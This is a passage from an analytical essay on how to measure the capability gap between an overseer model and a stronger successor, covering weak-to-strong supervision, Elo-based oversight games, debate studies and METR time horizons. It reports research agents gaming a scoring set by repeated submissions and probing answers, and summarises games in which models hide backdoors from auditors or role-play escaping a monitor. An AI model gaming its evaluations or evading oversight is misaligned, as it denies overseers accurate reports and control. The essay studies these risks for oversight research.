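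Several of the agents' methods rely on the same idea as the confidence loss. One of them, which reached 0.78, estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong, using signals such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model's answers before training agree with the label. It then corrects the labels accordingly, trains the strong model on them, and repeats the process twice using the trained model's predictions.

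The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Some agents trained many versions and kept the one that happened to score highest, and others worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On the coding task, which the researchers had set aside to check whether methods transferred, agents could run the code to get answers without using either model.

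The best method worked on mathematics and coding as well as chat. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the strong model's untrained answers were much worse. When Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they had not drawn out the larger model's preferences properly, because they only asked it to choose A or B in a single token.

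Even with a generous discount for overfitting, the same two models gave a PGR of 0.23 with one set of methods and up to 0.97 with another, although the gap between the models was the same in every unit. How well supervision works across a given step also depends on how much research has gone into the supervision, and much of that research may be specific to one pair of models and one dataset.

Anthropic's next project moved to problems that are easier to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, such as deception, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. This is useful evidence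 that a fix can still work after a step of that size. But the results were scored with benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues say do not exist for tasks such as scalable oversight.

### Predictors other than compute

Two groups have tested whether something other than size predicts how well weak supervision works. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) compares the two models' internal representations, the numbers into which each model converts its input. It estimates how much the strong model can learn from its representations that the weak model cannot learn from its own. The larger this estimate, the more of the weak model's errors the strong model should pick up. Computing it requires examples of the task but not their correct answers, which is an advantage over PGR.

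Xue and colleagues used 28 smaller language models to supervise Qwen-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Among supervisors below a certain size, size hardly predicted the student's error, while the new measure still predicted it well. In a second experiment, on predicting the properties of molecules, some smaller supervisors produced better students than larger ones, probably because the smaller ones had trained for longer. Longer training uses more compute, so this is evidence against size as a unit but not necessarily against compute. The new measure has settings that the researchers must choose, and a developer could calculate it only once the successor had finished pretraining.

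*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how far two models make the same mistakes, building on a simple correction for chance. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time will both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, which counts as 68% agreement. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 84%, that is halfway from 68% to 100%, so their similarity is 0.5. The full version also accounts for the probabilities the models give and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

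Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, Goel and colleagues found that the student gained more when its mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's gain was −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. It fell to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so similarity still helps predict the gain, but much of the original correlation reflects accuracy.

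The students in this study were larger than their supervisors, with 7 to 9 billion parameters against 1 to 3 billion. But the supervisors had already trained on the task and started out 4.1 points more accurate, at 79.2% against 75.1%. After weak supervision, the students averaged 82.5%. With the usual ceiling of 86.3%, the PGR calculated from these averages is about 46%. Goel and colleagues argue that the true ceiling is 89.2%, because a student could also learn things that only the supervisor knows. This would lower the PGR to 33%.

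The study also tested models as judges, which is closer to what an overseer does. Qwen2.5-72B graded free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. It marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Among 130 models, the more capable ones tended to make mistakes more similar to one another's. If that continues, a later overseer could miss more of its successor's errors than an earlier one did at a capability step of the same size.

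Neither measure is among the five candidate units, and both describe a particular pair of models, not a distance along a scale. A chess experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* comes closest to testing another candidate. The puzzles came from a website that gives each one an Elo rating based on how often people solve it. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles only, with rating cutoffs between 800 and 1300, and tested them on harder ones. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but did no better, and sometimes slightly worse, on those rated above 2000. This shows roughly how many rating points above the training puzzles the improvement extends, but the ratings measure difficulty for people, and a puzzle that people find easy can be hard for a model.

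## Elo gaps between an overseer and a stronger model

An overseer in a bootstrapping chain has to judge work from a model that may be trying to mislead it. This resembles a contest, so the gap between the two can be measured with the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Of the five candidate units, an Elo gap is the only one that directly measures how often one side beats the other.

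### From odds to points

If an overseer has the Elo rating *G* and its opponent the rating *H*, the overseer's probability of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

Elo converts a rating gap into odds by raising 10 to the power of the gap divided by 400, and both numbers are conventions from chess. When the opponent is 400 points ahead, its odds are ten to one, so the overseer wins one contest in 11 and the opponent wins about 91%. The opponent wins about 64% with a lead of 100 points, 76% with 200 and 99% with 800.

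The ratings are logarithms of a simpler quantity. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise contests, each player has a strength, and the ratio of two strengths is the odds of winning. A player of strength 10 beats a player of strength 1 ten times in 11. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) gives the conversion:

rating = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(strength)

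The two players therefore have ratings of 400 and 0. Multiplying every strength by the same constant adds the same number to every rating without changing any prediction, so only differences between ratings are meaningful.

Lewis, who doubts that most measures of AI have meaningful intervals, accepts that Bradley–Terry strengths form a ratio scale of winning odds. A player of zero strength always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds against every opponent. Elo ratings form an interval scale, so every 100-point step multiplies the odds by the same factor, 1.78, but a player rated 1,400 is not twice as good as one rated 700.

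Elo ratings assume that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of three to one, and B beats C at the same odds, then A should beat C at nine to one, or 90% of the time. If A actually beats C only 75% of the time, no set of three ratings can match all the results, and the best compromise depends on which pairs met most often.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes 400 Elo points as exactly what independent sampling gains from a tenfold increase in compute. If a model makes ten attempts at a task and an identical model makes one, each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are ten to one that the first model made it. But someone has to recognise the best attempt, which is the problem the overseer already faces.

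### Oversight as a game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies the Elo formula to weaker models overseeing stronger ones. It calls the overseer the Guard and the model that tries to defeat oversight Houdini. In each game, 15 language models played one another in both roles. The researchers used how often each Guard beat each Houdini to fit two ratings per model, one for overseeing and one for deceiving. A single rating would not show whether models were improving faster at deceiving than at catching deception, which is the case that should worry a bootstrapping developer most.

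They also used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public website, as a measure of general ability. A visitor to the site writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The votes feed a public leaderboard.

Engels and colleagues expected a model's rating in any game to depend on its general ability in three phases. Below some threshold, the model cannot play and its rating is flat. Above that threshold, its rating rises linearly with general ability. Above a second threshold, the rating is flat again because play cannot improve once it is perfect, as it can be in noughts and crosses.

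Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thresholds lie at 1,100 and 1,300 general points and that the slope between them is one half. Models at 1,000 and 1,100 both have the lowest game rating. A model at 1,200 has a game rating 50 points above that, and models at 1,300 and 1,800 are both 100 points above it. The 500 general points between the last two models therefore make no difference to who wins.

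The researchers checked this shape on a version of the game Nim. Two players take turns to raise a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who says 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose, because they can always bring the total of the opponent's move and their own to five. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other. The ratings showed all three phases, with a ceiling among the models that had found the winning strategy. Some weaker models lay off the curve. The researchers suggest this may be because Arena ratings partly reflect what people like in an answer.

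### Success rates at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues used four further games to represent oversight. They fitted a line for each role in each game, then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the target model is 400 general Elo points above the first Guard. They allowed trusted models of intermediate ability to serve as overseers too, and used the number of these models that gave the highest success rate.

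| Game | Guard | Houdini | Effect of greater general ability | Success at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers who vote on whom to expel | A hidden enemy among them | Both ratings rise, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge | The debaters | The judge's rating rises, the debaters' stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A code auditor | A model that hides a fault in a program | Both ratings rise, Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
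| Wargames | A monitor at a fictional AI company | An AI role-playing an escape | The monitor's rating rises, the AI's stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

The same Elo gap gives success rates from 9.4% to 51.7%, depending on the game. General Elo points convert to game Elo points at a different rate for each game and role, and some games favour one side from the start. Results for Debate also depend on the question set. The main result comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and two other question sets gave similar curves. On a fourth, BoolQ, general ability made little difference to judges or debaters.

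The slopes can also measure something other than oversight. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs still worked. Among working programs, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the auditor. Much of Houdini's steep slope therefore reflects ordinary programming skill. Even so, the best Houdinis won no more than about half their games against the weakest Guards.

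The 51.7% figure for Debate is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on how many links the best chain had. With one link, it would be barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing between the two sides. With three, the judge would have to win about 80% of the debates at each link.

All four figures are extrapolations. The Arena ratings of the models in the experiment ran from 1,103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1,377 for a version of ChatGPT-4o, a range of 274 points, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed they would not plateau, although their model includes plateaus. I would trust the ranking of the games more than the percentages.

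### How many overseers to put in between

Engels and colleagues call bootstrapping "nested scalable oversight." For a given total gap, a developer can take a few large steps or many small ones. Smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks, and the process fails if any check fails.

The calculation is simplest when both ratings rise by one game point for every general point. Let *A* be the total gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final model, *D* the final model's lead over the first Guard in the game itself, and *n* the number of equal steps. The probability that every link holds is

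*p*(*n*) = (1 + 10<sup>(*D* − *A* + *A*/*n*)/400</sup>)<sup>−*n*</sup>

Here *A*/*n* is the size of one step, and *D* − *A* is Houdini's advantage over a Guard of equal general ability. One of the paper's examples sets *A* = 500 and *D* = 300, which gives the Guard a 200-point advantage when the two are equally able. With these values, the formula gives the following results.

| Steps | Size of each step | Guard wins each link | Whole chain holds |
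|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 points | 15% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 250 points | 43% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 167 points | 55% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 125 points | 61% | 13.5% |

Two steps, with one intermediate overseer, work best. Four steps work worse than a single jump, even though each step is four times as likely to succeed as the single jump.

The answer changes when the game heavily favours the Guard. Failures are then rare, the chance of a broken chain is roughly the number of links times the chance of failure at each, and calculus gives the best number of steps as

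*n* = *A* × ln 10 / 400

For a total gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 1,500 × 2.303 / 400 = 8.63 steps, and the best whole number is 9. Dividing the gap by the formula's result shows that the ideal step is always about 174 points, whatever the size of the gap. If the final model were 1,000 game points below the first Guard, a single check would fail about once in 300 attempts and a nine-step chain about once in 75,000.

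If the game favors neither side when the overseer and adversary are equally able (*D* = *A*), one step is always best. With a gap of 400 points, a single check succeeds 9.1% of the time, while two checks in a row, each across 200 points, both succeed only 5.8% of the time. This is a problem for the argument that bootstrapping is safe if the steps are small enough. In this model, small steps help only in a game where an overseer would usually beat an equally able adversary. Otherwise, a developer does better by improving the game first.

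The fitted games mostly behave the same way. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where the Guard's rating rises faster than Houdini's, the best number of oversight steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code it rises to two and then falls back to one, because Houdini gains the advantage at higher ability. The forum version of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* adds that success falls quickly to about zero once the gap passes roughly 1,000 Arena points.

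Engels and colleagues considered only equal steps, and a chain with uneven steps might do better. They tested single links and multiplied the results, but in a real chain a mistake at one link could make a mistake at the next more likely. They told the models to deceive instead of training them to, which may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. Their debaters always opposed each other, but advanced ones might cooperate against the judge. The hidden faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, and the simulated escape differs greatly from a real one.

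They hope that more realistic games will one day yield an estimate of the chance that powerful AI escapes human control. They take their benchmark for acceptable risk from other industries, such as the American requirement of fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 flight hours. In their most favourable game, the chain fails nearly half the time.

### What the general rating measures

Of the candidate units, a game rating comes closest to measuring the gap that matters for oversight, because it is based on how often the overseer wins. Engels and colleagues also fitted the relation between oversight success and the gap between the overseer and the model it oversees, which the fourfold rule lacked. A developer who knew the slopes of this relation for a real oversight method could calculate the success rate for a proposed capability step.

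To do that before training the successor, the developer would have to forecast its general rating, and could do so from compute. If ratings rise by a fixed number of points with every tenfold increase in compute, then strength is a power of compute, as *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* points out, and multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of Elo points. The forecast would then be subject to the difficulties of measuring effective compute.

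The general rating comes from a leaderboard. Stretching the leaderboard's scale uniformly would not change the predictions, because the fitted slopes would shrink to match. Uneven distortions are a problem, especially where the fitted lines extend beyond the data.

The pool of players is one source of distortion in Elo gaps. Chatbot Arena chooses which two models a visitor sees, and changes how often each appears as it adds and removes models. If two models were never compared directly, their rating gap comes from opponents they share, so a different set of opponents would have given a different gap if odds do not multiply as the formula assumes. The voters also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards have risen, which makes it risky to compare gaps from different years.

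Developers can also influence the ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which Engels and colleagues cite when they call Arena ratings imperfect, documented that some providers privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best. If ten equally good variants each get a rating with a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high. Arena also showed proprietary models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, which gave their developers more data for tuning models to the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes some of the problems to design choices and concessions to large providers that built up gradually.

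Even a perfectly run leaderboard of this kind would measure preference. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reviews evidence that such ratings reward perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrain factual correctness, honesty and safety. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that they measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not performance on long tasks with real consequences. A persuasive adversary may well be harder to judge, so the ratings might track part of the danger to oversight, but they test a Guard's ability to find errors least of all.

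### Work that is not a contest

Lewis's objection to Elo applies beyond leaderboards. In a game, being good and being likely to win are almost the same thing, but most work has no opponent. If one model beats another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to one, but that doesn't mean it is 1,000 times better at programming.

Winning odds are an imperfect guide even to skill at games. The better player wins more reliably in tennis than the better team does in football, so the same difference in skill produces a larger Elo gap in tennis. The best chess engines never lose to people, largely because they make no clear mistakes. They draw so often against each other that tournaments start them from unbalanced positions. When play is this close to perfect, a large difference in understanding may hardly affect the results.

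Part of this objection does not apply to an oversight game, since a scheming model and its overseer really are opponents. Elo fits less well when the successor is honest but makes mistakes its overseer cannot see, which Bowkis and colleagues regard as a serious danger in its own right. The overseer can still fail in that case, even though the successor has no Elo rating for deception.

### Later experiments on debate

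Debate was the most promising of the four games, and several groups have since studied it with newer models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose an answer to a programming or logic problem and a second copy criticise it. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. They compared this judge with one that heard only the proposer.

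Lewis's method of converting test scores into odds lets us express the gaps in Elo points. A model that solves half the problems has odds of one to one, a model that solves a third has odds of one to two, and the gap between them is 120 points. The table applies this method to the share of problems each model solved alone. The last column gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

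| Stronger model and judge | Solved alone | Gap | Change from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7%, 59.0% | 65 points | +1.4, within noise |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7%, 65.2% | 70 points | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2%, 52.0% | 95 points | −0.2, within noise |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5%, 28.8% | 231 points | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5%, 12.5% | 427 points | +14.0 |

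The first two pairs have almost the same Elo gap, but debate helped one judge a great deal and the other hardly at all. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was a better predictor than the Elo gap. Debate helped when the critic was better at this than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. They say this is only a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairs, but it suggests that a developer should measure skill at judging directly.

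In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a larger study that included human judges, Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues inferred the gap between debaters and judges from leaderboards, which they acknowledge is a limited measure. By that measure, people were further behind the debaters than the proprietary AI judges were, yet people gained clearly from the debate and those AI judges did not gain reliably. A smaller gap therefore doesn't guarantee a more useful debate. This doesn't contradict Engels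 and colleagues, who measured how often a judge wins, not how much the debate adds.

In bootstrapping, the overseer's verdicts may also be used to train the successor, which can change the gap during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) examines this for training on feedback from an AI judge. With a deliberately weakened judge, adding a final rebuttal from the first debater brought the trained model's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals when they tested models without training them. The training study suggests that how fast a judge's verdicts deteriorate may matter more than their initial accuracy. Ratings fitted before training would capture only the initial accuracy.

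## Task time horizons: from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6

Elo's formula also works for a model attempting a task, with completion counted as a win. The odds of a win depend on the model's ability and the task's difficulty. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, and expresses each model's time horizon in the same unit. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about two and a half times as long as that of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released ten weeks earlier.

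### From human timings to a curve

METR introduced the time horizon method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. The version used for the current Opus figures has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from seconds to more than 20 hours.

METR pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task typically gets about four human attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. When a task has no usable timing, for instance because too few people succeeded, METR relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The share is much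 higher among long tasks. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the model's predicted chance of success. METR fits *h* and β separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks. METR gives each task less weight the larger its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

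Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

For Opus 4.6, *h* is 719 minutes, and figures in Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR imply a slope of about 0.6. At a success rate of 80%, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is

719 × (1/4)<sup>1/0.6</sup> = 719 × 0.099 ≈ 71 minutes.

Opus 4.6's horizon would be well over 12 hours if the required success rate were one in three. The curve is shallow enough that the model should still complete about 40% of 24-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, the 50% horizon would have been the same, but the 80% horizon would have been three hours.

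A 50% success rate at a given task length is usually an average over tasks on which the model's chances differ widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the suite, where 83% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task were all passes or all fails, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated attempts were independent. Much of what a model can do therefore depends on something other than task length, which helps an overseer who can tell in advance which tasks the model will fail.

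### The step in doublings

METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. That is a 2.45-fold increase, or about 1.3 doublings (log₂ 2.45). METR had estimated that horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards, and every 89 days from 2024 onwards. The step equals about 170 days of progress on the first trend or 115 on the second, and Anthropic made it in ten weeks.

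The 80% horizon rose by only about 40%, according to Lewis. The difference between the gains at 50% and 80% success rates matters a lot for an overseer. On Joshua Clymer's ladder of working times, where each rung is double the one below, the same tests put Opus 4.6 more than one rung above Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate but only about half a rung above it at 80%.

The curve also shows the step as a change in success rate on a task of fixed length. Opus 4.5 completes a 293-minute task half the time, and putting *t* = 293 into the formula for Opus 4.6 gives 63%. A gain of 13 percentage points is a clear improvement, but it sounds far smaller than "two and a half times the horizon".

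### How the second number moved

In February 2026, METR published an initial time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. Within a month it corrected this to about 12 hours, and other defensible analyses of the same attempts give even lower figures.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First published figure | About 14 h 30 min |
| After the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Other reasonable curves | Down to about 8 h |
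| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The March correction fixed a mistake in the fitting program, which had penalised steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction changed the strongest models' horizons most, because they fail relatively few tasks in the suite and their curves cross 50% near its upper edge. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Opus 4.5's horizon fell about 8%, from 320 minutes to 293, while Opus 4.6's fell about 17%. The step between them shrank from 1.4 doublings to 1.3.

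The choice of curve can matter more. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them, and those failures flatten the whole fitted curve. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Across the alternatives Barry tried, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two.

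Lewis has a plausible explanation for this odd result. METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the longer ones separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. A long task resembles a chain of small actions that must all succeed. If one model gets each action right 99% of the time and another 98%, the first will complete a chain of 50 actions 61% of the time and the second 36%. A single slope therefore fits the combined set of tasks poorly.

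When Barry removed the 34 tasks whose contents are public, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons moved by only 5–10%. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks in which the model has to optimise something. Opus 4.5 never succeeded at one of them and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the successes are legitimate. If so, there is no reason to exclude them, but it is uncomfortable that the result depends so heavily on so few tasks. If Opus 4.5's horizon moved by no more than 10% in either direction, the step on private tasks is between 0.4 and 0.7 of a doubling.

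Noise in the human times is harder to deal with. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest probably look that way partly because someone overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of models that can do them. Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This cut the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but Barry warns against relying on the result and cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data, distinguishes ordinary measurement error, which distorts the fitted slope, from error in which the true times scatter around an assigned value, which leaves the slope unchanged.

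Some of these errors affect both models equally and cancel in a comparison. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is a practical reason to measure the step in doublings rather than minutes. But the errors do not cancel near the upper end of the task suite. Noise in the timings had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 but a large effect on that of Opus 4.6.

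METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 in January ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so its upper end was slightly above the later estimate for Opus 4.6. This doesn't imply that the two models might be equally good, because METR calculates each interval separately and the models faced the same tasks. An interval for the ratio of their time horizons would be more useful. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, larger than any choice about the analysis.

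By then the suite had few hard tasks left, and METR called it nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added much longer tasks with its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

### Minutes against doublings

Lewis thinks that reading the time horizon literally, as an amount of capability measured in minutes, leads to an absurd conclusion. Opus 4.5 would have 293 minutes of capability and Opus 4.6 would have 426 more, so one version update would have added more capability than all AI research up to Opus 4.5. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than everything before it, so Lewis doesn't think the problem is limited to one unusually good model at the edge of the suite.

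Lewis argues that the horizon is roughly an exponential function of the raw score, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. METR's formula treats the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability, and because every model attempts every task, that ability depends almost entirely on how many tasks the model completes. Each additional 6 percentage points of raw score doubles the horizon about once, so 1.3 doublings correspond to about 8 points. An earlier essay, *How to game the METR plot* (2025), made the related argument that accuracy on the largest part of the suite predicts METR's trend by itself.

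An exponential could still be the right description if the tasks vary exponentially in how much ability they demand. Lewis offers another explanation, that the curve is steep partly because people's working times grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. Someone who knows the multiplication tables answers instantly, while a child who hasn't learned them has to calculate. A single question on a graduate mathematics exam could take the person who knows the tables weeks of study. The times span many orders of magnitude, but few people would say that mathematical ability does. The same reasoning implies that the length of a "two-hour task" depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the hired professionals at tasks taken from METR's code, presumably in part because they knew the code.

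The best argument for minutes is that employers already pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful. Time is also a ratio scale, unlike any benchmark index. Lewis accepts that this helps a little, but doubts that horizons convert into economic value at any steady rate. Between 2025 and 2026 the horizon rose from about one hour to about five, while METR's studies of software engineers using AI put the effect on their speed anywhere from 20% slower to 20% faster, with many caveats.

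There is a better case for treating doublings as an interval scale. On METR's curve, a model's odds of success on a task are (*h*/*t*)<sup>β</sup>, where *h* is the model's time horizon, *t* is the task's length and β is the slope. If two models have the same slope, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds on every task by 2<sup>β</sup>, which is about 1.5 when β is 0.6. A doubling would then equal about 72 Elo points, whatever the task's length. Assuming a common slope is reasonable because Barry found that curves with one shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than curves with a separate slope for each model.

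Doublings of the time horizon work as a unit only if each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models by fitting a flexible curve that relates the logarithm of human time to difficulty for AI models. The curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so tasks in that range are about equally hard. Once a model can do the 3-minute tasks, it can do many of the 30-minute ones. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings.

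Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 of the measures they used. Most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2–15 minutes. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, and the step from 293 to 719 minutes lies on a nearly straight part. Their analysis therefore casts doubt on comparisons between this step and those of 2023, but gives little reason to revise the size of the step itself. They warn, however, that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches, which a method that assumes a straight line would miss.

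Their model also estimates each AI's ability directly, without converting it to time. Oddly, these estimates match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore show ability at these tasks well and working time slightly less well. This mostly helps with sizing a capability step, because it supports counting doublings as METR reports them, even in the range where the minutes are misleading. Lewis's wider objection still applies, since ability at METR's tasks could relate unevenly to ability at software work in general, let alone alignment research.

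### What METR says a horizon is not

METR has spent a lot of effort correcting people who read too much into the chart. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Nor does it mean that the model can replace an experienced employee for 12 hours. The people METR times are skilled but new to each task, like new hires or freelancers, and a professional who knows the project would often finish sooner.

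A task's length also has to come from one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them. Debugging a system for many hours counts as a long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Time horizons are therefore more relevant to bootstrapping than a count of output, since a crowd of weak overseers has the most trouble with work that must happen in order.

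METR found that horizons outside software follow similar exponential trends but have very different absolute values, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The method barely works in some fields. In a METR study of video understanding described by Nguyen and Fithian, human time correlated only weakly with AI success. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark and warns against reading them as fixed properties of a model. A developer planning to use Opus 4.6 for alignment research therefore can't assume that it is 1.3 doublings ahead of Opus 4.5 on that work.

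### Finishing work and checking it

METR chose tasks that a program can score, which keeps its measurements clean but means that no overseer had to work out whether Opus 4.6 had succeeded, as one would in bootstrapping. METR has also reported that agents perform substantially worse when reviewers judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. An overseer who relied on the tests would therefore accept some work that is not good enough.

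The length of a task is a poor guide to how hard the result is to check. One 12-hour task might produce a program that a thorough set of tests can verify in minutes. Another might produce a research report in which a reviewer has to retrace every step and an early mistake could take longer to find than the report took to write.

Minutes may be a better unit than doublings for measuring the reviewer's workload, though they are a poor unit for ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it. Work at the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 would then take 29 minutes to check, and work at that of Opus 4.6 would take 72. A team that allows an hour per review could keep up with the older model but not the newer one. Another 1.3 doublings would bring the review to nearly three hours. If checking time instead grew with the logarithm of the work's length,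 the same steps would add little to the review. Which pattern is more accurate probably varies by type of work, and the horizon does not measure it.

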